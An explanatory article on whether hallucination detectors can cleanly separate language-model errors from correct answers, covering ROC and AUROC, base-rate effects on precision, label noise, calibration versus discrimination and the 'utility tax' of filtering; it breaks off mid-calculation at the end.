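# Can hallucination detection separate errors from correct outputs cleanly?

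## How a hallucination filter's mistakes are counted

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact. These statements are called hallucinations. Because they read just like the rest of a model's output, researchers have built detectors meant to identify them so that software can flag or remove them. People disagree about whether a detector can do this without also discarding correct answers, because they count its mistakes differently.

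In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each answer was a possible birthday in the right format, but the real date is in autumn.

That is an error about the world, but a model can also contradict a text that the user has supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two invented outputs. In one, a model names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. In the other, a model summarises an article about a company that missed analysts' expectations and writes that the company exceeded them. The summary can be checked against the article alone, but checking the Nobel answer requires some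 record of who won. An answer can also be true and still contradict its source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model correctly answers 1998. Researchers also differ on what counts as a hallucination, and *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) excludes false answers that agree with the model's training data. The argument that clean detection is out of reach mostly concerns errors about the world, which can't be checked against a supplied text.

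### From a score to a filter

A detector gives each output a score for how likely it is to be a hallucination. A higher score usually means a higher risk, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, follows this convention.

The score can come from many places. One common method is to put the same question to the model several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the case of a model that, asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their method samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes an entropy over the groups. In its simplest version, with $p_k$ as the share of answers in group $k$, the score is

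$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

Ten answers with one meaning give 0. An even split between two meanings gives about 0.69, and ten different meanings give about 2.3.

A hallucination filter combines a detector, which scores each output, with a threshold. When an output scores above the threshold, the software flags it, deletes it or replaces it with an abstention, a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Models can also abstain without a filter, and how often they do so greatly affects how many wrong answers they give. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got somewhat fewer right, 16.0%, but only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained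 on the other 63.2%.

With a filter in place, each output meets one of four fates:

| | The filter flags it | The filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | True positive: an error caught | False negative: an error reaches the user |
| **Correct output** | False positive: useful knowledge suppressed | True negative: a correct answer reaches the user |

A filter's result is "positive" when it flags an output as a hallucination, just as a medical test is positive when it detects a disease. A false positive is therefore a correct output that the filter flags, and a false negative is a hallucination that it misses.

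Clean separation would require a threshold with no false positives and no false negatives. Semantic entropy can produce both. In one false positive, a model was asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service and correctly answered "1 October 1998". Some of the repeat answers gave the full date and others only the year. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, which raised the entropy enough to mark the correct answer as a likely fabrication. False negatives can occur when the model has absorbed a popular misconception from its training data. The model repeats the misconception every time, so the entropy is low. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is unsuited to such errors.

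### The ROC curve on six answers

Suppose a detector scores six answers, three of which are wrong. The table ranks the answers from most to least suspicious. The last two columns count the answers a filter would flag if its threshold were just below that row's score.

| Score | The answer is | Errors caught, of 3 | Correct answers flagged, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | wrong | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 2 | 0 |
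| 0.6 | correct | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | correct | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | correct | 3 | 3 |

A threshold of 0.65 flags no correct answers but misses one of the three errors. Lowering it to 0.3 flags all three errors, but also one correct answer. No threshold avoids both mistakes, because the correct answer at 0.6 scores higher than the wrong one at 0.4.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots those last two columns as proportions. The vertical axis shows the share of errors that the filter catches, and the horizontal axis shows the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, which runs from the bottom left, where the filter flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. If the filter separated errors from correct answers cleanly, the curve would pass through the top left corner, where every error is caught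 and no correct answer is flagged.

AUROC is the area under this curve. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. Three errors and three correct answers make nine pairs. The error scores higher in eight of them (the exception is an error at 0.4 against a correct answer at 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that separates errors from correct outputs cleanly gets 1.0. A value under 0.5 means that the detector tends to score correct outputs higher than errors. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on the output of four small open models and found that three of the detectors gave slightly higher scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones.

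An AUROC summarizes every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. A developer who can tolerate losing only one correct answer in fifty cares only about the far left edge of the curve, where two detectors with the same total area can behave very differently. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated such a pair in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, and recommend measuring only the area under that edge when it is the part that matters. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers with a score of 0.8 are wrong 80% of the time.

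### The same filter on a better model

Suppose a filter catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. It checks 1,000 answers from each of two models. The weaker model gets 250 wrong and the stronger one gets 50 wrong.

| | 250 errors in 1,000 | 50 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 200 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 150 | 190 |
| All flags | 350 | 230 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 17% |
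| Errors let through | 50 | 10 |
| Error rate among answers let through | 7.7% | 1.3% |

The filter's precision, the share of flagged answers that are errors, falls from 57% on the weaker model to 17% on the stronger one. For every four errors it removes, the filter also removes three correct answers on the weaker model and nineteen on the stronger. The same filter looks worse as the model improves because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to flag by mistake.

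In general, if a share $\pi$ of the answers is wrong, and the filter catches a share $t$ of the errors and flags a share $f$ of the correct answers, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If a filter flags 80% of errors and 20% of correct answers ($t = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$), most of its flags are right only when more than a fifth of the answers are wrong. To regain 57% precision on the stronger model while still catching 80% of its errors, the filter would have to flag only about 3% of correct answers.

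Richardson and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations. At one fixed point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 when there was one positive case for every 9 negatives and 0.39 when there was one for every 99, while the AUROC did not change. Some statisticians consider this stability a fault. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when one class is rare, and prefer a curve that plots precision against the share of positive cases caught. Richardson and colleagues reply that such a curve mixes the quality of the classifier with the make-up of one dataset. Both measures seem useful for a hallucination filter, because AUROC describes how well the detector ranks answers and precision describes how often a flag is correct for someone using a particular model.

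A detector's AUROC can differ widely from the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a detector of the word or word-fragment where a hallucination begins had an AUROC of 0.900 but a precision-recall area of 0.330. Only 2.4% of the fragments were such starting points. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, reports the opposite pattern for the detector RadFlag. On one model, its AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, but its precision-recall area was 0.73. That model hallucinated on 76.5% of the questions, so almost any flag had a good chance of being right.

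Thresholds transfer poorly between datasets for the same reason. Cherif tuned thresholds on questions that the models got wrong 93% of the time, then applied them to other datasets and measured the results by F1, which combines precision and the share of errors caught. On a set with 74% errors, the average F1 was 0.82, slightly below the 0.85 that flagging every answer would have scored. On school science questions with 2.5% errors, it was 0.06. That exact figure means little because the set had only five errors in 200 answers, but F1 is expected to fall as errors become rarer.

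The worked example makes the questionable assumption that the 80% and the 20% stay fixed as the model improves. Richardson and colleagues likewise held the spread of scores within each class constant. A real model may first stop making the errors that a detector catches easily, which would lower the 80%. It may also become more consistent when it is correct, which would lower the 20%. The base-rate effect applies either way, but only measurement can show how these two rates change.

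### Three claims that are easy to run together

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models may be unable to separate their true answers from their errors well enough to remove hallucinations without also losing useful answers. This argument combines several claims that need different kinds of support.

**When a detector scores some correct answers above some errors, no threshold can avoid both false flags and missed errors.** Any threshold low enough to flag such an error also flags the correct answer scored above it, and raising the threshold enough to clear that answer misses the error. This limit applies only to that detector's scores. Another detector might score every error above every correct answer among the same six answers.

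Whether a filter sacrifices too many correct answers depends on how the loss is measured and how bad one considers an error to be. Yona and colleagues use the term "utility tax" for the share of correct answers lost in reducing errors to a target level. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple filter on four frontier models. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the filter reduced right answers on SimpleQA from 71% of the questions to 61%, and wrong ones from about 28% to 9%. If only right answers count, the model's score falls by ten points. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, its score rises by about nine points, and the other three models also improve.

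Poor results from existing detectors don't prove that every future detector will have to trade catching errors against keeping correct answers. Yona and colleagues only conjecture that this trade-off is unavoidable for models working without outside tools, and they discuss the opposing view that models hold a usable signal of truth which better methods could extract. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes hallucination as mathematically inevitable, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) denies this because a model can abstain. Both statements concern what a model produces, not what a detector can find. A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates, but it doesn't separate errors from correct answers. A detector that checked a register of births would catch all three of DeepSeek's wrong dates, even if the model kept inventing new ones.

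## Whether "correct" and "hallucinated" are sharp categories

Some argue that no filter could cleanly separate correct outputs from hallucinated ones because the two shade into each other. They usually point to how a language model works. According to Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, when words become numbers inside a model, "things get fuzzy and meanings get blurred". Scott Logic's *LLMs don't hallucinate* (2024) argues that a model only ever guesses a plausible next word, so hallucinating and not hallucinating are "causally indistinguishable". The essay *The Wrong Word Is Doing the Damage* adds that a human applies the label later, after checking the output.

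Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects that most academic work treats hallucination as binary when real cases are messier. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, notes that the field has no quantitative definition of hallucination, and that whether an output counts as one may depend on the user.

These complaints are about two different problems, vagueness and mixing. An output is vague when no fact settles which label it deserves. Reiter's example is a tourist attraction 10 km away that a model describes as "close". Mixing means that every output has a definite label, but right and wrong outputs come from the same process and look alike. DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday show mixing without vagueness, since each date is wrong. OpenAI's formal analysis of hallucination assumes sharp categories, classifying every plausible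 output as either an error or valid.

The two problems have different remedies. We could check DeepSeek's guesses against a register of births, but only a labelling rule can settle what counts as "close", and another rule might be just as reasonable.

Correct and hallucinated outputs may also be distinguishable despite their shared origin. Furze (2026), in *What are AI hallucinations?*, agrees that one mechanism produces both, but points out that a probable answer tends to be true when the training data repeats a fact often, and has "nothing solid underneath it" when the data is sparse. The finished text may not show this difference, but semantic entropy detects part of it by sampling the model again.

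There is some direct evidence that correct and hallucinated outputs overlap in the text itself. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, ran outputs through a text encoder and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Natural hallucinations from two datasets lay among the correct outputs, while hallucinations a model had written on request stood apart. The map compresses one encoder's representations into two dimensions, so outputs that overlap on it may still differ in ways a detector could use.

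### Hard cases

A model that picks birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries. If truth decides the label, that lucky guess is clearly correct. But the model produced it the same way it produced the wrong answers, so a detector that measures the model's uncertainty will probably flag it. Yona and colleagues complain that tests of AI agents, models that act through tools such as search engines, often reward those that "luck into" a right answer despite bad reasoning. They would judge the process as well as the result, which is a different standard from truth.

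**A rounded or outdated figure.** Brunello imagines a model that reads that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres (1,083 feet) tall and reports 1,083 metres. That is plainly an error. "About 300 metres" is harder to classify, because it is accurate enough for a tourist but not for an engineer. Researchers settle such cases by setting grading rules. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), the instructions for the automatic grader allow "correct vagueness" and answers that give somewhat more or less than the reference. Whether an outdated answer counts as an error depends on the date of the question. The benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids this problem by asking only about facts that don't change or about a stated time, such as who was US president in 1995, but users of a deployed model rarely limit their questions this way.

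Datasets differ in how they label claims that may be true but that the supplied source doesn't support. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from models that had to work from supplied documents. It labels a claim that the documents don't mention as a hallucination even if it might be true, for example that a restaurant takes credit cards, but tags these claims separately so that other researchers can apply a different rule. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "benign" for unsupported additions that a reader would accept, and "questionable" for cases on which people may differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49% of its FaithBench summaries if only "unwanted" hallucinations count, and in 84% if all three kinds do, which moves it from fourth of ten models to joint seventh. FaithBench contains only summaries that detectors disagreed about,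 so both rates are far above normal. Most of the gap between them comes from the difference between whether a claim is true and whether a document supports it, rather than from vagueness, since each of these questions usually has an answer.

Checkers can give different verdicts on a sound inference that the source never states outright. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the rules for a free trial. The source states, in separate sentences, that only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension, that only new users with verified identities are eligible, and that eligible users may request one extension of seven days. A model concludes that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days. No single sentence supports this, so a checker that reads the source in small pieces finds no support for it, while one that reads the whole text accepts it.

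Other inferences are likely but not certain, and these can be truly vague. A commenter on Reiter's post notes that "insulin-dependent" follows from a record of type 1 diabetes but not from one of type 2. Common-sense assumptions, such as that a patient has two arms, fall between strict logic and guesswork, and hardly any summary could be written without them.

A literally true statement can also mislead. Reiter cites a basketball report that credits Marc Gasol with leading the Grizzlies and then states that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would call this a hallucination because it leads readers to believe Thomas played for the Grizzlies, while a fact-checker who looked only at the number would mark it correct.

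### One wrong date in a long answer

Suppose a biography contains twenty dates and one is wrong. The biography is a hallucination if judged as a whole response, but 95% correct if judged claim by claim. At the level of entities (names, places, dates), the error is one date, and at the level of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, it may be a single digit.

Yu and colleagues flag an entire answer if any claim in it contradicts the source or lacks support. Under that rule, long answers are often flagged even when the model is quite reliable. If each of twenty claims has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of answers will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). In RAGTruth, 43% of responses contain a hallucination, although the annotators marked only about six passages per thousand words.

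This matters for filtering because even a perfect detector of flawed responses would discard the nineteen correct dates along with the wrong one. It would separate flawed responses from correct ones cleanly, but it would remove far more true claims than false ones.

Smaller units avoid that loss, but their edges are hard to place. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, show the same prediction scoring from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences, each with its usual metric. They also measured how well people agree on the edges in 154 outputs, each marked by several annotators. They scored one annotator's marks, as if they were a detector's, against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when overlapping characters earned credit and 0.29 when only identical passages did. In 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed,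 one person's marks lay inside the other's, with the same number of passages. Those annotators had probably found the same error and disagreed only about where it started or stopped.

### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement can flatter annotators when hallucinations are rare, so researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

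where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both flag 10% of answers at random, they will agree on 82%. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups, and for all three 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Annotators agree most when they have a reference answer to check against. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence, counting a hedged wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic questions and answers, two reviewers checked labels that experts had already assigned. Bao and colleagues had eleven annotators, most of them specialists, compare 660 summaries with their source passages. In *Do Androids Know They're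 Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), three people marked the smallest passages that would have to change to make each response faithful to its source.

| Study | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Answer against a verified reference | κ = 0.94 to 0.98 |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Hallucination or not | κ = 0.92 |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Detailed type of hallucination | κ = 0.80 |
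| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or unwanted | α = 0.75 |
| Bao and colleagues | The same, with "benign" counted as consistent and "questionable" as a third class | α = 0.58 |
| *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* | Any hallucinated passage in the response | κ = 0.39 to 0.55 |

Some of these figures probably overstate agreement. The HalluTruthQA reviewers could see the labels they were checking, which tends to raise agreement. The FaithBench annotators discussed their differences before the final count, and their first-round agreement was sometimes as low as 0. However, they saw only hard cases, which tends to lower agreement.

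Annotators can disagree because they overlook things, so low agreement doesn't prove that the categories are vague. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators to check answers against documents of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, but when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Calling annotators right makes little sense unless some fact settles the labels. Niu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of passages, which fits the difficulty of deciding where a hallucinated passage starts and ends.

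### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Annotators' oversights end up in the datasets. When researchers re-annotated 408 of the RAGTruth responses, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then rechecked the whole test set of 2,675 responses. They used a language model to find 1,546 responses where its labels differed from the original annotation, and two of the authors reviewed each one. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases. The two reviewers settled more than 99.5% of the cases they reviewed, which suggests that most of the added hallucinations had been overlooked and few were borderline. This evidence would be stronger if the team weren't also testing its own detector on the new labels, since a stricter reading of the source could explain some of the increase.

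Other datasets have similar faults. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned version of SimpleQA, found incorrect reference answers in the original and kept 1,000 filtered and revised questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), an automatic check of 1,749 fact-verification items flagged 344 (20%) as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled, and human reviewers then examined them.

Wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose a share $a$ of the outputs labelled "hallucination" are really correct, and a share $b$ of those labelled "correct" are really hallucinations. If the label errors are otherwise random, a detector that ranks every true error above every correct output will have a measured AUROC of

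$$1 - \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

The reason is that AUROC compares pairs of outputs, one labeled correct and one labeled hallucinated. When one of the labels is wrong, the pair actually contains two errors or two correct outputs, and the detector has even odds of ranking them as the labels do. When both labels are wrong, the detector ranks the pair correctly but the ranking is scored as wrong.

If 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the answers labelled "hallucination" consist of 225 real errors and 75 correct answers, so $a$ is 0.25. Among the 700 answers labelled "correct", 25 are errors, so $b$ is about 0.04. A perfect detector's AUROC on these labels is 0.86. With a better model that gets only 50 of the 1,000 wrong, the same rate of label errors leaves 45 real errors among 140 answers labelled "hallucination", and the perfect detector's AUROC drops to 0.66.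 As models improve, tests therefore need cleaner labels to give an equally good detector the same score.

Real label errors are rarely random, and they can raise a detector's score as well as lower it. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on their own dataset, first with carefully checked labels and then with several kinds of faulty ones. Flipping 15% of the labels at random lowered the measured accuracy of a language model acting as judge from 75% to 66%, close to the expected 67%. But when another language model supplied the labels, which were right only 75% of the time, a judge given a few worked examples had a measured F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.69 on the clean labels. Most likely, the judge and the labeller made the same mistakes. A good detector may therefore get a low score, and a detector may get a high score only because it resembles whoever wrote the labels.

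### Short questions with one answer

Detectors also fail where there is hardly any vagueness, which is the main objection to blaming vagueness for their failures. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) explains that SimpleQA is restricted to short questions with a single answer because long responses with dozens of claims are hard to grade. Yona and colleagues make the same restriction, and explicitly set aside ambiguous questions and contested claims. Their argument that removing hallucinations means losing correct answers is therefore about the cases where the labels are clearest.

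Even on SimpleQA, the filter that Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro let some errors through and removed some correct answers. A few faulty reference answers may have distorted the results, but they probably don't explain most of the failures. Vague categories also don't explain why semantic entropy misses popular misconceptions, since these are definitely false.

Even on FaithBench, where borderline cases are common, vague categories explain fewer of the detectors' errors than they first seemed to. Bao and colleagues found in 2024 that the best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 71.9% for a small open model using the FaithJudge method. The labels were as disputable as before, so much of the earlier failure must have come from the detectors.

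Vagueness rules out a perfect score wherever people can't agree on the right label, which includes a fair amount of summarising and advice. But it can't explain why a filter suppresses a correct date or passes an invented one. For those failures, the argument depends on mixing and on whether a detector's scores for right and wrong answers overlap.

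## Overlapping confidence scores and what a threshold costs

Newer models answer more short factual questions correctly without looking anything up. Yona and colleagues think most of that gain comes from storing more facts, and little from models getting better at distinguishing facts they have stored from facts they haven't. A filter relies on that ability to separate errors from correct answers. Yona and colleagues call the shortfall in this ability a discrimination gap, and their conjecture that filtering must always remove some correct answers depends on the gap never closing completely.

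### Calibration without discrimination

Low confidence corresponds to a high hallucination score, so a filter based on confidence flags low-confidence answers. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy at every level, so that 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence are correct, for example. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the score distinguishes individual correct answers from errors.

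A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate errors from correct answers. In Yona and colleagues' example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. Given 100 such answers, a threshold below 0.6 lets all 40 errors through, while one above 0.6 discards all 60 correct answers.

In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each of their answers to 524 test items. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, but its choices did not separate its errors from its correct answers, since 94.3% of the kept answers and 94.4% of the withdrawn ones were right. Cherif found a milder mismatch among six detectors, where the best calibrated was not the best at ranking answers. Semantic entropy was the best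 calibrated, but only after Cherif reversed its scores, which ran slightly the wrong way. The best at ranking was a method in which the model evaluates its own answer.

Good calibration is fairly common, at least in models trained only to predict text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, these "base" models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems also worsened calibration.

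This sort of overconfidence is less of an obstacle to filtering than it sounds. A developer with some labelled answers can rescale the scores to match the observed success rates. Rescaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination. AUROC depends only on that order, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats as a weakness that makes it less useful in deployment. Yona and colleagues instead recommend that researchers put discrimination ahead of calibration. They seem to be right about filters, because the order of the scores determines which combinations of missed errors and rejected correct answers are possible. Calibration then helps the developer choose among them.

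### The price of removing one more error

As the six-answer example showed, once a correct answer scores as more suspicious than an error, no threshold on that score can avoid both mistakes. With thousands of answers the overlap becomes a rate of exchange. Suppose the confidence is calibrated and the threshold stands at $p$. Raising it slightly removes a batch of answers of which a share $p$ is right and $1-p$ is wrong, so each further error removed costs

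$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

correct answers. At 60% confidence the price is one and a half correct answers per error. At 90% it is nine.

Whether that is too much depends on how bad an error is. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a scoring rule that sets this explicitly. For a chosen level $\tau$, a correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and an abstention scores zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.85$, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85, so one error cancels between five and six correct answers.

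Could a cleverer rule than a simple threshold escape the exchange? For fixed evidence, a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 rules it out. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply it to the choice between answering and abstaining. Let $z$ be whatever the detector observes about an answer, let $p_c(z)$ be how often that observation occurs among correct answers, and let $p_w(z)$ be how often it occurs among wrong ones. The best rule computes the likelihood ratio

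$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p_c(z)}{p_w(z)}$$

and flags the answers for which it is lowest. Among all rules that lose the same share of correct answers, this one lets the fewest errors through.

If a filter may lose at most 100 correct answers, it should flag the answers with the lowest $\Lambda$, because they include the most errors per correct answer. Any other rule flags some answers with a high $\Lambda$ while passing some with a low one. Swapping the two groups, in amounts that contain equally many correct answers, catches more errors without losing more correct answers. Any score that ranks answers in the same order as $\Lambda$ works equally well, because the rule depends only on that order.

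Heng and Soh show that a classifier's highest class probability is such a score if it equals the chance of being right for each individual input. This condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which only has to hold on average over all answers that share a score. The model that always reports 0.6 is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it meets the stronger condition only if all its answers are equally likely to be right.

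### How a better score reduces both mistakes

Neyman and Pearson's result applies to detectors that observe only $z$. A detector that observes more can do better, and if used properly, the extra information can't make it worse, since the detector could ignore it.

A further check might split the earlier 100 answers at 60% confidence into two groups of 50, with 45 right answers in one and 15 in the other. If the groups are rescored at 0.9 and 0.3, the new score is as perfectly calibrated as the old one. But flagging the weaker group now catches 35 of the 40 errors and loses 15 of the 60 correct answers. With the constant score, a filter could only flag answers at random, so catching 35 errors would mean losing about 52 correct answers. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.81.

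Answers with the same confidence score can differ in how likely they are to be correct, which statisticians call grouping loss. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with repeated answers. Calibration was close to perfect overall, but when they split the people by nationality, it was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. A filter that also used nationality could therefore do better than one that used the score alone.

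It is less clear how much better the scores could be. The total squared error of a confidence score divides into a part due to miscalibration, a part due to grouping, and a remainder that no regrouping can remove. For these birth dates, with all values multiplied by 100, the total was 11.4. Miscalibration accounted for 1.3 of it. Chen and colleagues could attribute only 0.2 to grouping, but their method gives a minimum, so the true figure may be higher. *Beyond calibration* (2022) reports that grouping accounts for a larger share in some image and text classifiers. In the image classifier ConvNeXt, for instance, grouping contributed more error than miscalibration did.

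Terven and colleagues show most directly that a system can both release fewer wrong answers and withhold fewer correct ones. They froze the model Qwen3-14B, collected its answers to 2,000 trivia questions, and compared ways of choosing which answers to release. The baseline asked the model whether its answer was true and calibrated the result. The alternative, called a selector, was a copy of the model with a small trained add-on. It had learned from 8,000 earlier answers to judge correctness from the question and answer alone. Averaged over two thresholds, the baseline released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong.

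That comes to about 156 right and 46 wrong answers per 1,000 questions from the baseline, against 264 right and 45 wrong from the selector. The number of errors hardly changed, but users got over two thirds more correct answers. Neither system consulted any outside source. The selector extracted more information from the same text, so "given evidence" has to mean the particular score in use, not everything that a question and its answer contain. The gain only partly carried over to another set of questions, NQ-Open, where the selector beat the baseline but still scored lower than a system that always abstains.

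Combining two imperfect scores can help when one separates answers that the other scores the same. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of one small model's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, because the model gave the same answer every time. These included both correct answers and hallucinations, so no entropy threshold could separate them. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, gave these answers different scores and often rated the hallucinations as riskier. Across four small models and three sets of questions, using both signals generally gave a better trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more questions than entropy alone. The main exception was the hardest medical questions.

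### The simulated filter

To measure how many correct answers are lost when confidence scores overlap, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for correct answers from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which leans towards 1, and scores for errors from Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans towards 0. They chose these distributions to resemble a calibration plot from Nakkiran and colleagues, then rescaled the scores to make calibration nearly perfect, so that any remaining difficulty in telling errors from correct answers would come from overlap. The rescaled scores separated the two with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers (the "utility tax").

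These two distributions are simple enough to check by hand. If the filter discards everything with a raw score below $t$, then

$$\text{correct answers lost} = t^{1.8}, \qquad \text{errors let through} = (1-t)^{1.3}.$$

Errors start at 25% of questions and have to come down to 5%, so a fifth of them may remain:

$$(1-t)^{1.3} = 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; 1-t = 0.2^{1/1.3} \approx 0.290 \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx 0.710 .$$

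The share of correct answers lost is $0.710^{1.8}$, or about 54%. The published figure is 52%, and the difference probably comes from random sampling and from the rescaling, which merges neighbouring scores into steps.

In the simulated filter, the likelihood ratio is $1.8\,t^{0.8}$ divided by $1.3\,(1-t)^{0.3}$, which rises steadily with $t$, so a plain threshold is the Neyman–Pearson rule. No other rule based on these scores would reject fewer correct outputs while catching the same share of errors.

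Per 1,000 questions, the filter removes 200 errors and 405 correct answers, about two correct answers for each error. The ratio is much higher for the last few errors removed. A raw score of 0.710 corresponds to a confidence of about 82% after rescaling, and at that level the filter removes $0.82/0.18$, or roughly four and a half, correct answers per error. Someone who thinks an error does five times as much harm as a correct answer does good would choose a threshold at least this strict. Someone who weighs the harm and the good equally would stop at a confidence of 50% and lose far fewer correct answers.

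For better detectors, Yona and colleagues put the tax at about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they find in published tests on realistic factual questions. It falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

### Five per cent of what?

The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, which is how Yona and colleagues' appendix defines the error rate. Per 1,000 questions, the filter above lets through 345 correct and 50 wrong answers, so 12.7% of the answers given are wrong. That is about one in eight, whereas many readers will take "a hallucination rate of 5%" to mean that one in twenty of the answers they receive is wrong.

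The following calculation, made here and absent from the paper, applies the same curves to the stricter target. If 5% of the answers given may be wrong, the threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{0.25\,(1-t)^{1.3}}{0.25\,(1-t)^{1.3} + 0.75\,(1-t^{1.8})} = 0.05 .$$

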